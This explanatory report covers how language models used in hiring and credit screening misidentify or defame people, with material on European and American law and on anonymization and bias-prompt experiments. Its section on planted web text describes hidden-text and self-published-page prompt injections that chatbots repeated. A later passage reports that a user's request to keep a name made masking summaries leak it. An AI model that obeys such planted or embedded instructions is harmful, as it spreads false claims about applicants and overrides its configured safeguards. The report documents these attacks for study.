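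In September 2026, the judge in Keene's case refused to extend that reasoning to search. He wrote, according to Reason, that someone who looks up a person's net worth on Google wants facts, and that many people would not open the linked page to check them. Keene still has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because the court treats him as a limited public figure. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint, which alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026, although he had complained three times in 2025 and Google had apologized. Judge Adams also let Starbuck's case continue, but he relied on ordinary pleading rules and left the new questions about AI for later.

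German courts have gone further. On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), temporarily barred Google from repeating most of the claims about the two publishers. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law normally holds a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own content, because it restructures the sources into a new text with claims that none of them contains. It also rejected the argument that users should check the links. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability on other legal grounds, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's highest civil court.

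These rulings would help an applicant only if the system wrote something false about them, because defamation law concerns statements that reach another person. If a model lowers an applicant's score because it confuses them with a fraudster, but the recruiter sees only a score of 48 and the comment "limited match", the recruiter has not read any accusation.

### When the model searches the web

A model usually needs many mentions of a person in its training text to recall facts about them, but with live search, one page is enough. The software sends the applicant's name to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the prompt alongside the résumé. The page may be a day old, and the person may not appear in the model's training text at all. Live search thus exposes ordinary applicants to errors that previously affected mainly people with a large web presence.

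The system can retrieve a page about the wrong person, as apparently happened to MacIsaac, or misread a page about the right one, as Keene alleges. Stored associations can also affect how the model interprets what it finds. But live search can replace outdated or invented biographical details with current facts, and a link gives the applicant something to dispute. In the Munich case, later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

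Employers may not know whether a model has searched the web. In *Who Gets Named*, Dmitrij Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search to recommend real estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities. He found that his first 600 requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had run without search, because the interface he used did not support it and gave no warning. After he fixed this and repeated them, 23% of that model's answers still had no citation. An employer could likewise wrongly assume that every claim about an applicant came from a web page.

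### Planted web text

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence what these systems write about a person. In 2023, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, added white text on a white background to his own page, asking Bing's chatbot to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and it did. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

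Żatuchin found that answers naming an individual cited that person's own website 2.6 percentage points more often than other answers did. This suggests that people's descriptions of themselves reach the models, but it doesn't show that having a website causes a model to name someone. Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, also has a commercial interest in the subject.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time, including one that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network in Ukraine. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found a much lower rate, about 5%, and concluded that chatbots mostly repeated such stories when reliable sources on the subject were scarce.

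Few reliable sources exist about most job applicants, so a page falsely accusing an accountant in Ohio might be the only detailed one about her, whereas a false accusation against a president would appear among thousands of news reports. There seems to be no public case of someone sabotaging an applicant by publishing a false accusation, but doing so requires little skill. If a developer trains a model on the page, the model can learn the accusation, and taking the page down will not remove it from the model.

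### Data protection in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to employers, lenders and AI developers. Article 5 requires them to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. noyb relies on this duty in Holmen's case and wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine. Articles 15 to 17 let people see their data, have it corrected and, in some circumstances, have it erased.

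These rights work best when there is a record to inspect. Staufer reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from searches for a person's name. Google can act on these by changing its index. An employer can show an applicant the résumé, the prompt, the score and the model's explanation, but not what the model recalled, because ordinary screening software doesn't record that. Correcting the applicant's file also doesn't change the model.

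Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the result. The rule can still apply when an employee clicks "reject". In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could cover a hiring score that determines which applications a recruiter opens.

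European regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. As Staufer explains, the Hamburg and Danish authorities have argued that they don't, because weights hold statistical relationships between tokens rather than facts about people. The European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national authorities, says developers can't assume a model is anonymous and have to assess whether someone could extract personal data from it by reasonably likely means.

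The Board's case-by-case test fits the evidence better than the Hamburg position does. Some models can repeat real email addresses exactly, which is hard to explain if their weights contain no information about the addresses' owners. In support of the Hamburg position, a model has no separate record for each person, and many of its correct answers about ordinary people are probably guesses. The Board's test allows for both findings, because under it a model could contain personal data about a celebrity and none about most applicants.

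The dispute determines whether a person can demand changes to the model itself, though such changes may not be technically feasible. It matters less for a single hiring decision, because if an employer receives an assessment containing a false claim about a named applicant, that assessment is personal data on either view and the accuracy duty applies to it.

### The AI Act's delayed rules

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment or for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to assess these systems before sale, monitor them in use and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers and lenders will also have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

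Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law took effect on July 27. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers hiring and credit. Until then, applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

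### American background checks and credit denials

American law dealt with namesake errors long before language models. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his TransUnion credit report flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In 2021, the Supreme Court limited damages to the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses.

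He could sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for employers, lenders and others. These companies must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible and investigate disputes. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to obtain a report. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy, so they can point out if it describes somebody else.

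Whether the Act covers a model's stored knowledge is much less clear. The Act doesn't usually apply when an employer does its own research on an applicant. A vendor that gathers outside information about applicants and sells assessments of them looks more like a reporting company. A vendor whose model only learned about an applicant in training falls between these two cases.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles someone who is refused a loan to the specific main reasons for the refusal. If the applicant's name lowered the score, a letter citing their income would be wrong, but the lender might have no way of knowing that. Federal law does not give job applicants a comparable general right to reasons.

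Some state and local rules apply directly to hiring software. Gao and colleagues note that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. These audits also compare groups. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

### The Workday case

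The main American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is about discrimination against groups. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The reported claims don't concern what a model had learned about him or any other named person.

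In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge later kept the California-law claims in the case because Workday is headquartered there. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Mills, the hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027.

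Workday's arguments show how difficult it would be to bring a case about stored knowledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says it is a vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. It says two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age discrimination claim. An applicant who suspected that a model had confused them with a namesake would have to show that it had read their file and then that it had made this mistake. They couldn't prove the mistake with statistics about thousands of applicants, which can support a claim of age discrimination.

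### Should true information count?

Suppose a model correctly recalls that an applicant for a bookkeeping job has a conviction for embezzlement, which the résumé leaves out. The employer would want to know. Applicants choose what to put in their résumés, so a rule that limits employers to the application file can reward people who hide relevant facts. Employers already pay for background checks, and a recruiter could find the same conviction in a newspaper. If information is public, true and relevant to the job, using it should lead to better decisions on average.

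The main objection to relying on a model's recall is that the applicant can neither see nor contest it, because there is no source to show them. A recruiter who finds a news story about a conviction can show it to the applicant, who may reply that an appeal court overturned the conviction or that the story is about someone else.

The information may also be accurate but describe someone else with the applicant's name. Suppose 50 people, including the embezzler, share a name and are equally likely to apply. The chance that this applicant is the embezzler is 1 in 50, or 2%. If the applicant lives in the embezzler's city, and only four of the others do, the chance rises to 1 in 5. A human investigator would keep checking until the answer was clear. A model that returns only a score doesn't show whether it compared the applicant's details with the embezzler's, and it could penalize all 50 people.

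The court in Keene's case noted that his drug conviction had been expunged, or removed from his record. Web pages still mention the conviction. A model that repeated it would be accurate, but using that information would undo the decision to give him a fresh start.

The case for using outside knowledge is strongest when reputation is part of the job, as it is for a chief executive or company spokesperson. Even then, the employer doesn't need to rely on what the model recalls about an applicant. It can have the model score only the application file, then check the finalists separately, confirming their identities, citing sources and giving them a chance to respond. This takes longer, and some dishonest applicants will reach the final round before anyone catches them. For most jobs these drawbacks seem acceptable, because the employer still gets the relevant facts and the applicant can correct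 false ones.

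## Removing names and what still gets through

An employer that wants a model to judge only the application file can remove the applicant's name before the model reads it, as Employ's hiring software does. The model then can't use the name to guess the applicant's race or to recall a news story about another person with the same name. But detection software misses some names, the rest of the file may still show who the applicant is, and removing too much information can make the model's judgment worse.

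### Three steps on an invented résumé

Anonymization usually starts with software that looks for names and replaces each one it finds with a placeholder. The software may also mask employers, schools, dates and places. The table shows a short invented résumé before and after these replacements.

| Stage | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Maya Torvelund. Finance manager, Orrinvale Foods, Leeds, 2016–2023. Led a team of 12. In 2022, Torvelund reported the invoice fraud that led the chief executive to resign. BA in economics, University of York, 2015. Treasurer, Leeds Women's Rowing Club. |
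| Names replaced | PERSON_1. Finance manager, Orrinvale Foods, Leeds, 2016–2023. Led a team of 12. In 2022, PERSON_1 reported the invoice fraud that led the chief executive to resign. BA in economics, University of York, 2015. Treasurer, Leeds Women's Rowing Club. |
| Employers, schools, dates and places also replaced | PERSON_1. Finance manager, ORG_1, PLACE_1, DATE_1. Led a team of 12. In DATE_2, PERSON_1 reported the invoice fraud that led the chief executive to resign. BA in economics, ORG_2, DATE_3. Treasurer, ORG_3. |

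The software has to find both "Maya Torvelund" and "Torvelund" and give them the same placeholder. If the second became PERSON_2, the model would attribute the fraud report to someone else. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that avoids this by numbering people and organizations in order of appearance and applying the same list to the whole document. In a transcript from Apple, for example, "Apple" becomes ORG_1 and "Tim Cook" becomes PERSON_1 throughout.

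Replacing the name leaves the reputations of Orrinvale Foods and the University of York in the file, along with a strong hint that the applicant is a woman. The last version removes these if the software recognizes the rowing club as an organization. If it recognized only "Leeds", the words "Women's Rowing Club" would remain. The last version also hides that she spent seven years in the job, which an employer may need to know. It still mentions the fraud, so a model that had learned about the case from news reports might identify her.

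Detection programs can also mask words that identify nobody. In Apple's transcript, the program replaced "today" and "annual" with date placeholders.

In a more thorough method, which Wu and colleagues took from Engelberg and colleagues, one language model masks the text and a second tries to identify the company and the date. If the second model succeeds, the first rewords the text and the second tries again. The cycle runs at most three times, after which the researchers keep the last version even if the second model can still identify the company.

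### Names that software misses

Names that resemble other words are hard to detect. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, built a test called AmBench from about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put the names into short passages where they could refer to either a person or a thing. In one, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site. Adomite is a real surname, but popular models took it for a substance, perhaps because it resembles the mineral adamite.

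The researchers measured recall, the share of names a detector finds, for 12 language models and two specialized tools. For comparison, they also tested 200 common American first names. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Common names | Ambiguous names, average | Names resembling minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 82% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 78% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 62% | 12% |
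| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 57% | 10% |
| Flair (specialized tool) | 96.5% | 76% | 41% |
| PrivateAI (specialized tool) | 99.5% | 63% | 18% |

For most detectors, recall was 20 to 40 percentage points lower for the ambiguous names. Software that mistakes a surname for a city may still mask the name as a place, but if it mistakes the surname for a mineral, the name stays in the file.

Pham and colleagues made the passages difficult on purpose. People recognized only about two-thirds of some of the hardest names as human names, compared with 97% of ordinary names. A name at the top of a résumé should be much easier to recognize. The employer also usually has the applicant's name from the application form, so its software can search for that exact text without having to recognize it as a name.

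Names that aren't on the form can still get through, such as a former surname, a referee's name or a username. In a test by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5-mini found 37% of Reddit usernames that look like ordinary phrases, compared with 87% of the usernames of the most active accounts.

Text that resembles an instruction can also interfere with masking. Pham and colleagues tested the summarizing step of Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyzes users' conversations and tells the model to leave names out. On average, 3.9% of the summaries included the ambiguous name, but this rose to 18.2% when the user's message ended with a request to keep the name intact. The same request made no difference for common names. An applicant whose cover letter asks for an unusual name to be spelled correctly might therefore cause the software to leave it in.

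Human checking can catch some of these errors. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses software to suggest what to mask in its rulings, but people decide. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports that an earlier project raised the software's recall from 83% to 93%, which still leaves about one item in 14 for people to find.

### When the rest of the text identifies the person

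A model can sometimes recognize a person from a text that doesn't contain their name. While preparing an experiment on university prestige, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, without internet access, correctly named who wrote six of the experiment's ten papers, even though the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. Earlier drafts and news coverage had apparently put the titles and authors into that data. To disguise the papers, the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts as well.

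Nyffenegger and colleagues studied the same risk for people in anonymized court rulings, using models that are now old. They ran several models on 7,673 Swiss rulings from 2019 and confirmed only one correct identification. They tested GPT-4 on just 50 of the rulings, and it replied that the person was not in the text. It may have been unable to identify the people, or its training may have made it less likely to guess.

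GPT-4 did much better at identifying people from Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. It read only the first 1,000 characters of each and made five guesses. In 71% of cases, at least one guess contained part of the right name, and the paper's combined score implies that the surname was right about 62% of the time. Rewording the biographies only slightly lowered the average score of the five open models compared on this point, from 0.29 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

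The researchers had manually identified the person in each of seven court rulings. None of the models could identify these people from the ruling alone. When GPT-4 also had relevant news articles, it identified five of the seven, though it gave the full name only once. An anonymized file may therefore protect someone from a model that works only from memory, but not from one that can search the news.

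Most of the newer evidence concerns companies. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to identify companies from masked transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. It identified 67% of the companies when the text had been masked by the detection program, and 9% when it had been masked by the more thorough method. The 9% figure may be too low for other models, because the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to prepare those transcripts, and a stronger model might recognize details that it missed.

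A 2026 study, *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, asked models which of four companies a masked news item was about. Commercial models chose correctly in 62 to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a method that used only how often each company was in the news. The clues included drug approvals and store counts. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models could often reproduce past economic figures almost exactly, and that neither masking nor instructions to ignore later information prevented this.

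Recognition matters if the model then uses what it knows about the company. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) tested whether models could predict which companies would have to correct their published accounts. A model given only the company's name did nearly as well as one given the full earnings call transcript. Masking did not prevent the model from recognizing the companies. *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasts, replaced company names with "Entity X" but claimed only that this reduced clues to the company's identity.

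These companies, like the people in Wikipedia, are well documented. If a model has stored nothing about an applicant, it can't identify them from memory, however distinctive their résumé is. Anonymization is therefore least reliable for people with a large web presence, who are also the people models are most likely to recall individually.

Removing names should work much better against namesake errors, in which the model mistakes a person for someone else with the same name. If an Ohio accountant called Michael Jordan removes his name from his résumé, nothing else in it suggests the basketball player. The same is true of someone who shares a name with a convicted fraudster, unless their careers are also similar. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but preventing these errors may be the strongest argument for removing names.

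### Race and gender cues in what remains

Even if a model can't tell who the applicant is, it may still guess their ethnic background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, note that Tan and colleagues found that models could infer ethnicity from anonymized résumés, mainly from the languages applicants listed. An employer could easily remove that line, so Chen and Xiao tested whether the rest of the résumé was enough.

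Researchers wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a closing section about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none of these. Every version listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models then either named the applicant's background or answered that it couldn't be determined.

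On average, the models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but when the cues were subtle, accuracy ranged from 8.6% for the worst model to 69.0% for the best. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

These guesses had almost no effect on scores. Chen and Xiao estimate that any general difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But all the applicants met every mandatory requirement and most of the models shortlisted everyone, so the test could easily have missed an effect on borderline applicants.

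An employer could delete the whole closing section, but this would also delete relevant volunteer work. For Maya Torvelund, it would remove evidence that she had managed a club's money.

Word choice can also reveal gender, especially if a language model helped write the résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 real job-matching profiles with 40 German and Turkish names and had several models write a German résumé for each combination. They then removed the names, converted feminine job titles to a standard form and trained a simple statistical program to guess from the remaining words whether the original name was male or female.

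| Model that wrote the résumé | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Chance would give 50% in both columns. The German word *Fachkraft*, meaning a skilled worker of any gender, was the most reliable clue that the name was female. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use a word with separate masculine and feminine forms. The researchers had merged those forms, but that didn't remove the clue, because the model was using a different word for women.

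The models were given the names before they wrote the résumés, so removing the names afterwards didn't undo their effect on the wording. The same problem could arise when one model summarizes applications and another scores them. Employers can avoid it by removing the name before the first model reads the file, but they can't control how applicants use such tools themselves. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether these word choices affect hiring decisions, and they think the pattern may depend on features of German. Their study also doesn't show that a model could recognize a person from their writing style.

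### Placeholders can change the answer

A placeholder should carry no information about the applicant, but it may still affect the model's answer. Ji and Rzepka replaced the names in their stories and sentence pairs with random letters, such as "vipkp qixby", after using two sentiment classifiers to discard strings that seemed strongly positive or negative. The remaining strings still confused the language models and did not remove the bias. Labels such as PERSON_1 may work better, because they probably appear in anonymized documents in the models' training data, but Ji and Rzepka didn't test them.

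Replacing real names with an ordinary one isn't necessarily safe either. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3's ratings were slightly lower for one common name, Greg Baker, than for all the others. If a hospital put that name on every file, it might lower every patient's rating a little.

Wu and colleagues found a more systematic shift. They had GPT-4o-mini rate ten kinds of credit risk from the original and masked versions of the same transcripts. When the detection program did the masking, nine of the ten ratings changed significantly, mostly upward. Four of them, including cash flow and liquidity, rose by about three to four percentage points. The more thorough method produced smaller increases. The researchers masked numbers and places as well as names, so the placeholders alone may not have caused the shift.

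If masking raises every applicant's risk rating by the same amount, their order stays the same. But a bank that chose its cutoff using original files would reject more applicants once it started masking names, so it would need to choose a new cutoff using masked files. The shift would also distort estimates of a name's effect that use a placeholder as the baseline. A tester can check for this by running the same file with several placeholders, such as PERSON_1, "the applicant" and a blank. If the scores differ, none of the placeholders is a reliable neutral baseline.

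### Deleting names before comparing texts

Anonymization has worked well for embedding models, which software uses to measure how similar two texts are. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, use three short stories to show how names can skew these measurements. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same in different words. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. Of 14 embedding models, 13 gave the two Alejandro stories a higher similarity score than the two stories about feeding the bird.

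The researchers then wrote ten sets of three paragraphs. Each set had an original, a paragraph with the same meaning but different names, and one with the same names but a different meaning. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity score than a pair with different meanings. Guessing would give 0.5. With the names in place, 13 of the 14 models scored below 0.5, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.21. After a language model deleted the names of people, places and organizations, all 14 scored at least 0.94.

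The names in these paragraphs always pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting them helped more than it normally would. A more typical test scored how similar machine-written summaries were to human ones and checked whether the scores agreed with human ratings. Deleting names improved the rank correlation for 13 of the 14 models, often modestly. It rose from 0.366 to 0.382 for text-embedding-3-large, for example, but fell from 0.359 to 0.322 for voyage-3-lite, the one exception.

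These results are encouraging for software that matches résumés to job descriptions, because Wilson and Caliskan had found that names affected such matching. A job description doesn't normally contain the applicant's name, so names that appear in both texts are less of a problem there than in the stories. But the name still changes the numbers the model produces for the résumé. Manchanda and Shivaswamy compared copies of book summaries that differed only in the characters' names, and the average similarity ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 depending on the model, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

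The researchers deleted the names without replacing them, which avoids any effects a placeholder might have. Deleting names can leave ungrammatical sentences, but that did little harm in these tests. The researchers warn against deleting names in tasks where identity matters.

### What masking removes along with the name

Wu and colleagues studied whether masking removes information that a model needs. In their example, an announcement that a company will lay off 10,000 workers suggests deeper trouble if it comes from a struggling retailer, but may suggest careful cost control if it comes from a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements could read "FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and the model can no longer tell them apart.

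The researchers measured the effect using 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. For each call, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely the rating agency S&P was to lower the company's credit rating within a year, then checked whether S&P did. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes. The table shows how much the actual probability of a downgrade rose when the model's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies. A larger number means the score was more informative.

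| Version of the transcript | Rise in downgrade probability |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points |
| Masked by the detection program | 4.7 points |
| Masked by the more thorough method | 4.9 points |
| Masked by the program, except numbers and dates | 5.8 points |
| Masked by the program, except people and organizations | 5.8 points |
| Masked by the program, except places | 4.9 points |

The masked scores were still useful on their own, but they added nothing detectable to the original scores. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, gave similar results, although GPT-4o's masked scores may have added a little. Masking also weakened predictions of stock returns, investment and sales growth.

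Look-ahead bias does not appear to explain why the originals did better. If it did, the original scores should have been especially accurate for calls from before October 2023, whose outcomes the model could have learned. The researchers checked calls from the previous year and found no such advantage. The result was the same when they asked about downgrades within three months, a window that made the outcomes more likely to be in the training data.

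The most useful version for employers may be the one that masked people, organizations and places but kept numbers and dates. It lost only 0.3 of the 6.1 points, while masking everything lost 1.4. This suggests that removing only names loses much less than removing every specific detail.

### Lost evidence and changed readings

Masking can change which evidence a model cites or how it interprets the same evidence. To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to give each transcript a risk score on ten factors that S&P uses, such as competitive position and liquidity, and to quote the passage that best supported each score. They then compared the model's answers for the original and masked versions.

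Evidence displacement occurs when, after masking, the model stops citing a passage or cites a different one instead. The number of quoted passages fell by only about 4%, but many of the passages changed. For competitive position, the model chose the same passage in only 34% of cases after the detection program masked the text, and in 30% after the more thorough method.

Interpretive distortion occurs when the model cites the same passage in the original and redacted versions but scores it differently. For example, it might quote a sentence about debt both times but rate the risk higher when it can't see who owes the money or how much.

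To find out how much each effect contributed, the researchers calculated four scores for each company. One used the original evidence and the original interpretations, and another used the masked version of both. The two mixed scores each included only one of the changes. They then measured how much of the variation in downgrades each score could explain. The numbers in this example are invented:

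| Score | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Original | 10% |
| With displacement only | 9% |
| With distortion only | 8% |
| With both | 5% |

The total loss is 5 points, but the share due to displacement depends on which change comes first. Displacement costs 1 point if it comes first (10 − 9) and 3 points if it comes after distortion (8 − 5). The researchers used the Shapley method, which averages over both orders:

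displacement = [(10 − 9) + (8 − 5)] ÷ 2 = 2 points

distortion = [(10 − 8) + (9 − 5)] ÷ 2 = 3 points

In this example, displacement accounts for 40% of the loss and distortion for 60%. The real figures were similar, with displacement accounting for 40.6% with the detection program and 41.3% with the more thorough method, and distortion accounting for the rest.

The exact split is less certain than these decimals suggest. When the researchers put all the types of evidence into one equation, only the original interpretation of the shared passages remained a significant predictor. The evidence for distortion is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for displacement. A reviewer who checks that a masked file still contains all the important passages would not notice distortion, in which the model interprets those passages differently after masking.

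### From companies to people

These results apply most directly to business loans, where the applicant is a company and the file contains financial text. A model can use a company's name to recall its industry, size and debts, all of which affect its credit risk. A job applicant's name is much less useful, because it normally has no bearing on whether they can do the job, and the model has little stored information about most applicants. Removing the name should therefore discard little useful information.

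Employers, schools, dates and numbers are more like the details in an earnings call. "Led a team of 12" means something different at a small charity than at a large bank, and "cut costs by NUMBER_1" could describe a large saving or a trivial one. If an employer masks all of these, the model may well misread the applicant's experience as it misread the companies' finances. The employer could replace a company's name with a short description, such as "a food company with 900 employees". But the more thorough method sometimes used descriptions too, and its scores predicted downgrades only slightly better than those from the detection program. A description would need to include the facts that matter for the job.

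Removing names can also help, as it did for GPT-3.5's simulated trades in an earlier experiment by Glasserman and Lin. They left the figures in the headlines, and their older model may have been more easily distracted. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the value of a name depends on whether the model's knowledge about it is accurate and relevant.

Wu and colleagues also offer a way to find the files that masking affects most. Let R be the score from the original file and A the score from the masked one, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.90, so:

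anonymization gap = |A ÷ 0.90 − R|

Suppose an original file scores 1.8. If the masked version scores 1.62, the gap is 1.8 − 1.62/0.9 = 0. If it scores 0.9, the gap is 1.8 − 0.9/0.9 = 0.8. When the gap was one standard deviation above average, the masked score's link with later downgrades was about 37% weaker for the detection program and 24% weaker for the more thorough method.

An employer could calculate this gap for its own applicants from the correlation between its two sets of scores. But a large gap could mean either that masking removed useful information about the applicant's experience, or that it removed a harmful association with the applicant's name, in which case the masked score is better. Wu and colleagues could tell which score was better because they knew which companies S&P later downgraded. An employer would need to know how well the applicants later did the job, which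 it never learns about the people it rejects.

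## Changing the model instead of the file

An employer or developer can leave names in the file and try to stop the model from using them. The easiest way is to add an instruction to the prompt. A developer can also edit the model's internal activity, train it on text without names, or make it unlearn particular people. Most tests of these methods measure whether the model infers a person's group or recalls facts, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the methods work for an applicant whom the model recognizes or mistakes for someone else.

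### Fairness instructions

Anti-bias instructions can look effective in simple tests. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, telling GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias eliminated the racial gap in approvals. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. They used more than 100 real résumés for IT jobs, with names and pronouns signaling race and gender, and four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. They then added details to the prompt, such as a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page.

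The table shows how many percentage points more often the models recommended interviewing Black candidates than white candidates with the same résumé. Each figure is an average over the four instructions.

| Prompt, always with an anti-bias instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| With Meta's details | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| With Meta's details, reasons before the answer | 0.1 | 3.8 |
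| The same, accepting only the top 10% of candidates | 7.4 | 4.6 |

The models also tended to favor women, usually by a smaller margin. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so the models were probably not just following the company's stated values. All the prompts included an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment shows that bias remained despite the instruction, but not how much worse it would have been without it.

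Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, did make that comparison. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. When the models were instructed to disregard the name and not to infer gender from it, the gap was 0.137 points. The reduction was not statistically significant, though a cut of up to about 40% is within the margin of error. The researchers tested only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

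Replacing the names removed nearly the whole gap because it made the men's and women's files identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that had a placeholder instead of a name.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An employer could also tell a model to ignore everything it has learned about the applicant. The closest tests of this instruction involve events. To avoid look-ahead bias, researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date.

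*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that this works much better when the question is directly about the forbidden information. Three models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Screening resembles the indirect questions, because the employer asks whether an applicant would make a good bookkeeper, not whether he has committed fraud.

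Two models trained to reason at length did better on the indirect questions: DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%. However, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found more leakage in reasoning models than in others. They asked nine models to forecast events, some of which had happened before the models' training ended, using only information from before 2023. This instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between events the models could have read about and later ones. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the models' probabilities, which can reveal influences too small to change an answer.

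A comparison on the same questions from late 2024 suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not. The two models were about equally accurate on questions that neither model's training data could have covered.

About 98% of the models' written explanations that Li and colleagues checked contained no forbidden information, yet the forecasts still benefited from it. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for political ones, perhaps because political events get more coverage. If coverage has the same effect for people, an instruction to ignore stored knowledge would work worst for those who have been written about most.

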